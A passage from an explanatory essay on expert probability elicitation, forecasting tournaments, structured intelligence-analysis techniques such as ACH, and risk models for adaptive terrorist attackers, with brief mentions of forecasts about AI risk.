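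The calibration questions also have to test the same knowledge as the real ones. Volcanologists can be tested on past eruptions and reactor engineers on equipment records, but suitable questions are much harder to find for the risk of an AI system escaping human control. Someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into what such a system would do.

### Letting experts compare their answers

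Experts can also revise their estimates after seeing what others think. The oldest formal procedure for this is Delphi, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. Experts answer privately in writing, and a coordinator shares the answers and reasons with the group without names. The experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a senior or forceful colleague has less influence.

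In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but by the end the highest was about twice the lowest. Nobody could check whether the final answers were closer to the truth, and people may move towards the group just because they don't want to stand out.

The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", keeps the private answers but lets the experts talk, and does not ask them to agree. For the hospital battery, it could work like this:

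1. Five fire engineers read the same material. Each privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate for the chance that a fire spreads beyond the battery room.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names. Four best estimates are between 10% and 20%, and one is 60%. In the discussion, it turns out that the fifth engineer assumed that staff would prop the door open.
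3. Each engineer privately gives a second set of estimates. Some now allow for the open door, and the fifth engineer comes down to 40%.
4. The assessor combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

The discussion is useful even if the average hardly changes, because it shows whether the experts disagree about the danger or have imagined different situations. In this case, the hospital also learns that it should fit a self-closing door.

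When probabilities are small, the method of averaging can matter more than the choice of procedure. If one expert says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 100,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 20, but the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, while the geometric mean weights both equally on a logarithmic scale. An assessor should choose between the two methods before seeing the answers, and report the separate estimates as well.

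### What forecasting tournaments can test

Forecasting tournaments are the largest tests of how well people judge the probability of real events. Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts on politics and economics for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Simple statistical rules forecast better than the experts. Experts who explained most things through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially in long-range forecasts in their own field, so a tidy explanation is no reason to trust a narrative's forecast.

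Tetlock and Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast hundreds of events, most of which resolved within a year, and the project beat the other research teams. About an hour's training in topics such as base rates improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and working in teams also improved it. The project called the best 2% of forecasters in a year superforecasters, and most of them still forecast very well the next year. They often started from a base rate, split the question into parts and then adjusted for the details of the case, so their success doesn't show that either models or narratives are better. Rounding their forecasts to a few verbal categories made the forecasts less accurate.

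The project also improved its averages by moving them closer to 0% or 100%. If several people with different evidence each say 70%, their combined evidence may justify a higher figure. That adjustment makes sense when thousands of resolved questions show how far to move the average. It would lower an estimate of a 1% chance of disaster, and nobody would find out soon whether that was a mistake.

AI systems are now nearly as good as professionals at this kind of forecasting. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. An assessor can therefore use AI to get good estimates cheaply for some of a risk model's inputs, such as the number of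 ransomware attacks in the next few months. But these results still come from questions that resolve quickly.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about much longer periods. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists discussed threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether short-term accuracy was linked to long-term forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, particularly about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.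 The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

The superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. That record gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the danger from AI. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 and the specialists 8.6%. This is some reason to listen to the specialists about how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show that they are right about how dangerous it is.

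Waiting will not settle the two groups' disagreement soon either. If the risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, ten safe years would raise the odds of the lower estimate being right, relative to the higher one, by only about 0.3%.

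## Weighing evidence by a fixed procedure: intelligence analysis

Forecasters in these tournaments could reason however they liked, but intelligence agencies have trained many of their analysts to weigh evidence by a fixed procedure. Researchers have compared some of these analysts with colleagues who worked on the same problem without a set procedure. These experiments are the closest available to a controlled test of structure against unaided judgment.

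### Why agencies adopted the techniques

CIA officers such as Richards Heuer and Jack Davis promoted structured analytic techniques for years, but analysts were free to ignore them. That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which turned out not to have the weapons of mass destruction it was thought to have. Some of the most important evidence about Iraq came from an informant code-named Curveball, who said he had worked as a chemical engineer on a biological weapons programme. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) recounts that he had made the story up.

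A popular explanation for the error is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured belief and to discount the rest. In 2004, Congress passed a law requiring US agencies to use structured techniques, and the UK introduced similar reforms. In one such technique, the key assumptions check, analysts write down what they take for granted and ask what would follow if it were false. In another, the Team A/Team B exercise, two groups argue for competing explanations.

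The agencies did little to find out whether these techniques worked. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND report based partly on interviews in 2014, found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its analysis. Supporters of the techniques relied mainly on "face validity", arguing that it is reasonable to use a technique if it targets a known error in human thinking and seems to prevent it.

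### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is the best known of the techniques and the one that researchers have tested most. It has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses, ideally so that exactly one must be true.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
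4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few important pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion and the alternatives.
8. List future events that would support or undermine it.

The fifth step is strange because the analyst ignores every positive rating. In this invented example, a country is massing troops on its border, and analysts want to know whether it is about to attack or is only holding an exercise. The last two columns, which are not part of ACH, give the chance of seeing each piece of evidence under each hypothesis.

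| Evidence | Rating for attack | Rating for exercise | Chance if attack | Chance if exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood supplies reach the border | 2 | 0 | 80% | 40% |
| The army calls up reservists | 2 | 0 | 80% | 40% |
| The army cancels all leave | 2 | 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Airlines receive orders to avoid the area | 2 | 0 | 80% | 40% |
| The president goes on holiday abroad | −2 | −1 | 10% | 20% |
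| **Result** | **−2** | **−1** | **4.1%** | **0.77%** |

Under ACH, the exercise hypothesis wins with a score of −1, against −2 for an attack, although four of the five clues point towards an attack. Probability theory favours an attack. If the clues are independent under each hypothesis, multiplying the chances in each column gives the probability of seeing all five together, which is 5.3 times higher for an attack. An analyst who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of an attack at 84%.

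But exercises are much more common than attacks. If there are nine exercises for every attack, the same evidence puts the chance of an attack at only 37%. ACH has no step for including each hypothesis's starting probability. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) raised the same objection, and added that including many unlikely hypotheses can make the favoured one look stronger than it is.

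Heuer's rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but few questions in intelligence have evidence that could settle them as conclusively. A president's holiday, for example, can't refute the claim that an attack is coming.

The ratings are also vague, so analysts who agree about the evidence can reach different conclusions just by using the scale differently. Suppose three analysts agree that five clues count mildly against hypothesis A and that three other clues count more strongly against hypothesis B. Each analyst rates the clues against A as −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst rates each clue against B as −2, for a total of −6, and concludes that A is more likely. The second gives two ratings of −2 and one of −1, so the hypotheses tie. The third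 saves −2 for extreme cases, gives B a total of −3 and concludes that B is more likely.

Even intelligence agencies do not all use the same rule to weigh evidence. In a UK defence manual described by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, analysts judge how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, score that likelihood from 0 (less than 10%) to 4 (more than 75%), and add up the scores. This is the right question, but adding the scores distorts the answers. Evidence that has a one-in-a-million chance under a hypothesis should almost rule it out, yet it scores the same 0 as evidence with a 9% chance.

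### An experiment with 50 analysts

The most informative test of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) involved 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who were 28 years old on average and had about 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it on a problem. The other half worked on the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

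In the problem, the analysts had to judge which of four tribes a man from an invented region came from. The tribes were the Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, who made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts received 12 of the man's characteristics, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and the percentage of each tribe that shared each one. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so he was most likely a Conda.

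The analysts who used ACH did no better. Their probabilities were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a benefit of 2 points to a harm of 11. They are evidence against a large benefit on this kind of problem, but they don't show that ACH makes judgment worse.

Both groups made a more basic mistake. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.77 with ACH and 1.54 without it. The Tel Aviv physicians made the same error when they judged a patient's possible outcomes separately, and ACH has no step that would catch it. The two groups were also equally poor at ranking the hypotheses, which supporters could say is what ACH is meant to do. The rankings' average correlation with the correct order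 was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it, and only about a third of each group picked the right tribe.

ACH did make analysts much better at judging which of the 12 facts were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 among analysts who reasoned freely. But within the ACH group, those who judged the facts well were hardly more accurate about the tribe, whereas in the other group, good judges of the facts also tended to give better probabilities. ACH seems to have helped analysts recognise good evidence but given them a poor way of combining it. The researchers had not predicted this result, and nobody has yet repeated it.

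Dhami and colleagues went through the analysts' written work to see what they had done:

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all 12 facts | 92% | 68% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 64% | 100% of the 16 who could be checked |
| Picked the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

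The neglect of tribe sizes is the most damaging result, since the analysts had those figures and they mattered a lot. Most of the ACH group also broke the rule to ignore supporting evidence. Of the 25 analysts, 19 counted evidence on both sides, and only 5 relied solely on the evidence against each hypothesis. The experiment is therefore a fair test of training analysts in ACH, which is what agencies pay for, but a weaker test of Heuer's procedure as he wrote it. Stricter obedience is unlikely to have produced better answers, though, because the rule is a bad one.

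Fifty analysts is a small sample, and most were beginners. The problem was also artificial, with exact percentages, truthful information and a calculable answer. The researchers argue that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. This is only partly convincing, because Heuer wanted ACH to stop analysts from fixing on one explanation and overlooking others. The analysts were given a complete list of hypotheses, so the study couldn't test whether ACH does this.

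### Correcting the sums

The researchers then tried to improve the analysts' answers without asking them to think again. They made the smallest change to each analyst's probabilities that would make them add up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gave four hypotheses 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%, the correction takes five points off each, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the 50 analysts' average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15, and removed nearly all of the gap between the two groups. Dividing each probability by the total worked slightly better, with an error of 0.13.

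Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, which is 61% below the original figure. Most of this gain came from averaging just two or three people. These results look impressive, but the correct answers allow some revealing comparisons:

| Source of the four probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 0.26 |
| Analysts reasoning freely | 0.21 |
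| Random numbers, corrected to add up to 1 | 0.21 |
| All analysts, corrected to add up to 1 | 0.15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.14 |
| The tribes' shares of the population | 0.10 |
| All analysts, corrected and averaged | 0.09 |

Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have beaten the typical analyst, even after the correction. Copying the population figures would have been almost as accurate as averaging 50 trained people. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing extreme and impossible answers, which also improved random numbers. But averaging also brought out some real knowledge, since including more analysts made the ranking of the tribes more accurate and including more random numbers did not.

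Other researchers have also given more weight to people whose probabilities are consistent. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* describes earlier work in which this improved accuracy. But with the 50 analysts, this weighting did slightly worse than an ordinary average. An agency could get most of the benefit by using a spreadsheet to divide each analyst's probabilities by their total and then average the results from three people.

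### Results with other people and problems

Some earlier experiments found more benefit from structure. According to Artner and colleagues, a US military college reported in 2000 that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested ACH on 24 people, half of them experienced analysts. ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those without experience, partly because the experienced analysts showed less bias to begin with.

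Later experiments used messier evidence. Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases about criminal suspects, with informants of varying reliability and evidence described in words such as "likely". The cases had no single correct answer, so the researchers checked whether each person's probabilities were consistent with each other and with that person's own reading of the evidence. ACH gave no advantage on any test. People who used it also treated some worthless clues as if they favoured one side.

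Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to count two pieces of evidence separately even when one always accompanied the other. They did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see. In the border example, the call-up of reservists and the delivery of blood might both follow from a single order. Counting them separately would then exaggerate the evidence, which was also the problem with the hospital's two pumps.

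Martha Whitesmith tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the UK's Cabinet Office taught, using a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which participants received information. The study had only 46 participants, seven of whom worked in intelligence, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

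Analysts may also need less protection from confirmation bias than Heuer assumed. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19% used only supporting evidence and 15% used only evidence against. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who used just the evidence against, as ACH prescribes, did so, but that group had only nine people. Heuer's warnings may already have reached these analysts, which could explain some of their good habits.

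The same researchers found that the layout of the matrix matters. Among 161 university students and staff, those who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than those who saw them in columns, as in ACH, or read ordinary paragraphs. Rows let readers compare the evidence for one hypothesis by reading along a line. This suggests that some kinds of structure help, and that agencies adopted the ACH layout without checking whether it was the best one.

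A team centred on Syracuse University reached a similar conclusion about the order of the steps. It compared unaided reasoning with two kinds of online support, a technique with a fixed sequence and a more flexible one that the team had designed itself. US graduates recruited online produced better reasoning with the flexible version than with either alternative. The fixed technique resembled ACH but had no matrix and allowed people to count supporting evidence. The team judged the quality of people's written reasoning, which can be good even when the conclusion is wrong.

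Two reviews published since 2023 are negative about ACH. One covers six experiments and concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, though parts of it could be useful. It recommends that agencies stop requiring analysts to learn or use it. Mandel co-wrote that review and helped to run three of the six experiments, so much of the evidence comes from one group of critics. The other review also finds that ACH lacks support, but it finds some support for brainstorming and for devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against the group's view. Artner and colleagues are less sure about devil's advocacy, because some studies found that it made people more confident in what they already believed.

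### The case for transparency

Defenders of the techniques often say that accuracy is the wrong test, because a good analyst can be wrong about an uncertain event. Heuer argued in 2009 that agencies should judge the techniques by the quality of the analysis. On this view, the purpose of a matrix is to show colleagues how an analyst reached a conclusion and give them something specific to challenge.

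The 50 analysts' written work gives this argument some support. More of the analysts who used ACH considered all the facts, and many more tested whether their conclusion depended on a few doubtful points. All of them produced a matrix that a supervisor could read, but so did 16 of the 25 analysts who had no training in ACH.

A matrix is useful to a supervisor only if it shows the analyst's actual reasoning. In 9 of the 25 cases, the ACH analysts' conclusions did not match their revised matrices, and only one analyst applied the rating scale consistently. Among the analysts who reasoned freely and whose work the researchers could check, every conclusion followed from the scoring.

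RAND's review of real intelligence papers is more favourable. Artner and colleagues read 63 papers and found that the 18 that openly used a structured technique considered a wider range of outcomes and better separated assumptions from conclusions. This is useful to policymakers who need to prepare for surprises. However, most of the 18 presented alternative scenarios, which requires discussing more than one outcome, and many did not explain where the scenarios came from. Better analysts may also have been more willing to use the techniques. None of the papers visibly used ACH, so the review does not directly support it.

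Heuer also thought that a shared matrix would help groups see exactly where they disagreed. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In one small experiment, groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH, and confirmation bias persisted in all of them, especially when members started with similar beliefs. Every group used ACH, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Many analysts told RAND that the techniques take too long for urgent work, while supporters answered that the techniques save time later in editing and coordination.

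### Procedures that follow probability theory

A procedure can have numbered steps, a matrix and a total and still combine evidence in a way that makes no sense. The alternative is Bayes' rule, as in the border example. The analyst starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This takes account of both supporting evidence and base rates. If two clues are connected, the analyst has to estimate how likely the second is given the first.

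US analysts have used this approach occasionally. The National Research Council mentions its use to analyze the Cuban missile crisis and to track the chance of war in the Middle East. The arithmetic is easier when analysts count cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 military build-ups, 10 precede attacks and 90 are exercises. Blood supplies reach the border before 8 of the attacks and during 36 of the exercises. Of the 44 build-ups with blood supplies, 8 lead to an attack, so this clue alone raises the chance of an attack from 10% to about 18%.

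Brief training with diagrams of this kind seems to help. Karvetski and Mandel report an earlier study in which analysts judged the probabilities of two hypotheses and then chose between them. Before the training, only 53% chose the hypothesis they had judged more probable in all eight problems. Afterwards, 83% did. The study tested consistency, not accuracy, but the training reduced a basic error that ACH did not correct.

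Unaided experts can also do well if they state probabilities and someone checks them against what happens. The National Research Council cites research showing that Canadian intelligence analysts gave well-calibrated probabilities. Agencies that record forecasts and outcomes can learn which analysts and methods to trust, at least for events that happen soon enough to check.

Bayes' rule does not correct errors in the estimates analysts put into it. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret weapons laboratory, and an informant then says he worked there. They believe there is a 90% chance he would say this if the laboratory existed and a 5% chance if it did not. Bayes' rule then puts the probability of a laboratory at 82%. If they allow for the possibility that he is inventing the story to win asylum, and raise the 5% to 35%, the result falls to 39%. The calculation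 shows how much the result depends on the informant's credibility, but the analysts still have to judge whether to believe him.

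## Modelling attackers who adapt: terrorism risk

Informants can lie, and terrorists can change their plans. An arsonist who notices a guard at a hospital's front door may go round the back, whereas hiring the guard doesn't change how often the hospital's pumps fail. Cyber attackers and defenders also adapt to each other. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) cites 1993 research on airport metal detectors. Hijackings fell after airports installed them, so a model that covered only hijackings would have shown a large gain in safety, but terrorists switched to other kinds of attack and the overall effect was roughly zero.

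Attackers may also react to the risk assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a government that ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely, and a terrorist group that learns the ranking. The group avoids the top two because the government will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. It carries out the third, so the ranking turns out to be wrong. Another group might attempt whichever attack the government thinks most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking right, even a random one.

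A government can prevent this by keeping its assessment secret, but then outsiders can't check it.

### The 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

A 2004 presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat of biological attack every two years. The department based its first assessment, in 2006, on probabilistic risk assessment, the method used by reactor engineers. The assessment compared 28 biological agents using a single event tree, which covered how often a group would start an attack, what choices it would make, whether it would succeed, and whether it would attack again. Intelligence analysts estimated the probabilities of the attackers' choices, and other models estimated the harm. The department reported each agent's risk as a share of the total, so readers could see which agents posed the most risk but not how likely an attack was.

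DHS asked the National Research Council to review the method. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the reviewers unanimously advised against basing any decision on DHS's assessment until the department had corrected it.

The National Research Council's reviewers mainly objected that the event tree treated a terrorist's decision like the random failure of a valve. They wanted the model to calculate the probability of each choice from which attack best served the group's aims, given the defences the group could see. They suggested three ways to do this. In one, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then uses what it has bought to cope with the attack.

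The reviewers also thought the disease models required far more data than anyone had. They found an error in the formula for the expected number of repeat attacks, and added that even a correct formula would have been of little use because a first attack would change all the model's assumptions.

DHS (2008) rejected most of these criticisms in its reply to a draft of the review. It accepted only the error about repeat attacks, which it said had no effect on the results. Correcting the error would have changed every agent's risk by the same factor, so the shares would have stayed the same. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it also supports the reviewers' complaint about reporting only shares, because readers could not have detected even a 1,000-fold error in the total.

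The department also said that the reviewers had examined the wrong disease model, one designed for the 2008 assessment. The 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only 6 of the 28 agents. Outsiders can't easily check whether the department is right, because the assessment is classified.

DHS answered the main objection by saying that the intelligence analysts had already accounted for terrorists' aims and cunning in their estimates. It thought the reviewers' alternatives were unrealistic because they assumed that terrorists know which plan would do the most harm. The US government had spent a decade modelling such consequences and still could not always predict them. A realistic model would have to use the harm that terrorists expect to cause, and DHS had even less information about those expectations. This argument is the strongest part of the reply, because a model that assumes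 a perfectly informed attacker finds the worst possible attack, which may be very different from the most likely one.

DHS also said it had run a simpler scoring method in parallel, which matched 75–80% of the event tree's ranking. This agreement is weak evidence that the ranking was right, because both methods could rest on the same mistaken judgments. It also raises the question of how much the long event tree added.

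### Can one formula measure terrorism risk?

The argument moved to the journal *Risk Analysis*, where people from both sides took part. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the department's approach. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment. They started from a common formula:

Risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequence.

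If an attack has a 5% chance of happening this year, a 20% chance of succeeding if it happens, and would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded, the risk is 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 10 expected deaths. Ezell and colleagues call this a useful "first-order indicator". They accept that the probability of attack is the hardest part to estimate, and note that experts find it easier to say which of two attacks is more likely than to give a probability for either.

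To account for adaptation, Ezell and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities for today's defences and re-estimating them whenever the defences change. For example, equipping airliners against shoulder-fired missiles might discourage terrorists from using such missiles at all. But nobody can be sure that terrorists have noticed a new defence, so Ezell and colleagues suggest showing decision makers the old and new estimates side by side. They see "no fundamental difference" between basing a probability on current knowledge for a terrorist attack and for an engineered system.

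Brown, who had been on the review committee, and Cox disagreed. Defenders base their estimates on what they know, while terrorists act on what terrorists know. Brown and Cox illustrate the problem with invented records of two types of attack:

| Attackers | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
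| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both elite and ordinary attackers succeed more often with B. A's overall success rate is four times as high only because elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would strengthen the defences against A. If that pushed everyone towards B, the success rate of each group would roughly double. The example is contrived, since there is no explanation of why elite attackers chose the less successful method a thousand times. But it shows how an accurate record of past attacks can lead a defender to strengthen the wrong defences.

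Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have. They also cited Tetlock's research as showing that expert forecasts of political conflict are slightly worse than random guesses. That is too sweeping, because the Canadian intelligence analysts gave well-calibrated probabilities. Their other evidence, from an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting political crises, is more convincing. The system's target was 80% accuracy. Crude models that mostly assumed the current situation would continue came close to that target, but they missed every new conflict.

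### Two targets and one budget

Brown and Cox also work through an example in which a terrorist group can attempt only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 0.3 probability of success and attack B has 0.6, and both sides know this. A successful attack on an unprepared target kills a million people. The defender can spend its whole budget on one target, which would cut deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which would cut deaths at either target to 200,000.

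If the group can't learn anything more before it attacks, it will choose B. Defending only B then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the defender should protect only B.

Now suppose the group can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would succeed. There is a 60% chance that it would, and then the group attacks B. Otherwise it switches to A, where an attack succeeds 30% of the time. Defending only B still saves 540,000 lives, because it saves no one if the group switches. Splitting the budget now saves (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000, so it has become the best defence, even though the original probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 were correct.

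The group might also be able to investigate both attacks. In that case it chooses A if both would work and calls the attack off if neither would. The expected deaths in each case are:

| What the group can find out | Chance it attacks A | Chance it attacks B | Deaths if only B is defended | Deaths if the budget is split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
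| Whether each will work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last case, the group's overall chance of success is 72%, compared with 60% when it can find out nothing. Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk is lowest in this case because there is a 28% chance that no attack takes place, but this is misleading, since the attacks that the group calls off would have failed anyway.

The defender's mistake was to leave out what the group might learn. An event tree can include that as an extra branch, so the example is not an argument against putting numbers on terrorism. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 50% chance that the group can test B and a 50% chance that it can find out nothing. Expected deaths are then 120,000 if the defender protects only B and 132,000 if the defender splits the budget, so protecting only B is still better. Splitting becomes better once the chance that the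 group can test B rises above 62.5%. Brown and Cox agree that decision trees and game trees can represent an attacker's learning, and say that the problem is not the use of expert probabilities as such.

Often the defender has no idea what the group can find out. Brown and Cox then recommend a robust decision. The defender lists all the attack probabilities consistent with what it knows, works out each defence's worst expected loss across that list, and picks the defence with the smallest. Here the worst expected loss is 342,000 deaths if only B is defended and 144,000 if the budget is split, so the defender should split it.

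This is also a structured model. It still requires estimates of deaths and of each attack's chance of success, but the defender no longer has to guess how likely each attack is. In this example, the caution adds 60,000 expected deaths if the group can find out nothing. The result also depends on what the defender puts on the list. One far-fetched possibility can decide it, because the method doesn't weight possibilities by likelihood.

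Brown and Cox also want governments to spend less effort guessing where terrorists will strike and more working out which improvements would best help essential services survive an attack. For a power grid, they would ask whether losing a substation could black out a whole region, as an accident did in the north-eastern US in 2003. The answer would help governments prepare for storms as well as attacks.

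### Estimates of nuclear terrorism

Nobody knows how many terrorist groups could build or steal a nuclear bomb, or how many would want to use one. According to Downes and Hobbs, published estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, lists several estimates with the periods they cover:

| Who made the estimate | Estimated chance | Basis |
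|---|---|---|
| Richard Garwin, physicist (2007) | 10–20% a year, for a US or European city | Judgment |
| William Perry, former US defence secretary (2004) | 50% within a decade | Judgment |
| Graham Allison, political scientist (2004) | More likely than not, for the US | Judgment |
| Matthew Bunn, nuclear security researcher (2007) | 29% within a decade | Model |
| David Albright, nuclear weapons analyst (2005) | Less than 1% within a decade | Judgment |
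| John Mueller, political scientist (2008) | Less than one in a million per attempt | Model |

The top of Downes and Hobbs's range is Allison's estimate, which Scouras treats as covering a decade, not a year. Replacing it with Garwin's 20% a year hardly narrows the range. The two models disagree at least as much as the experts who relied on judgment, so modelling did not bring the estimates closer together. Scouras still finds the models more informative, because readers can see where each estimate came from.

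Bunn's model shows how little evidence there is. He put the chance that a group would succeed in buying nuclear material on the black market at 20% per attempt. Downes and Hobbs point out that this estimate rested on two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both of which failed. Bunn acknowledged this limitation. Both groups would fail 64% of the time if the true chance was 20% and 96% of the time if it was 2%, so two failures are too few to tell these chances apart.

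Some of the higher estimates have matched events poorly. If Garwin's rate had been right and stayed constant, the chance of no attack in the 15 years to 2022 would have been between about 4% and 21%. But governments spent billions of dollars on nuclear security over that period. If the warnings led to some of that spending, and it prevented an attack, the estimates could have been reasonable when the experts made them. Because defenders adapt too, a forecast meant to change their behaviour is hard to score.

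Downes and Hobbs conclude that numerical estimates of nuclear terrorism are misleading, and that models are useful mainly for finding out where experts disagree. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) is less dismissive. Its committee found so little direct evidence that it doubted whether an estimate of the overall risk would help policymakers. It saw more value in comparing risks, such as the sabotage of a nuclear facility and the use of a device that exposes people to radiation. It also saw more value in narrower questions, such as how often a border sensor would detect a given level of radiation and which facilities inspectors should visit. The committee's second report, also from 2023, found that US agencies often analyse such narrower questions but rarely the overall risk of nuclear war or terrorism.

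### Narratives and red teams

An expert can describe how attackers might respond to a new defence without giving a probability for each response. In a red-team exercise, people play the attackers and look for a way past the defences. Both methods should help anticipate adaptation, since someone playing the terrorist group would soon think of testing B and switching to A. No published experiment seems to have compared how well models, narratives and red teams anticipate real attackers. The second National Academies report says that good risk analysis includes "scenarios and exercises", but this is the committee's judgment, not a test result.

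Narratives don't produce agreement. In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), a leading terrorism researcher argues that people exaggerate the danger of nuclear terrorism, while a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center argues that the danger is growing. First-hand experience does not settle such questions either. Scouras reports that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in 100.

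Real break-ins give some idea of what a red team might find. The National Academies describe how an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee in 2012. They reached a building holding enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs and had time to hammer on the walls and sing before a single guard stopped them. The site had saved money by combining a new alarm system with the old one, which made false alarms about ten times as common.

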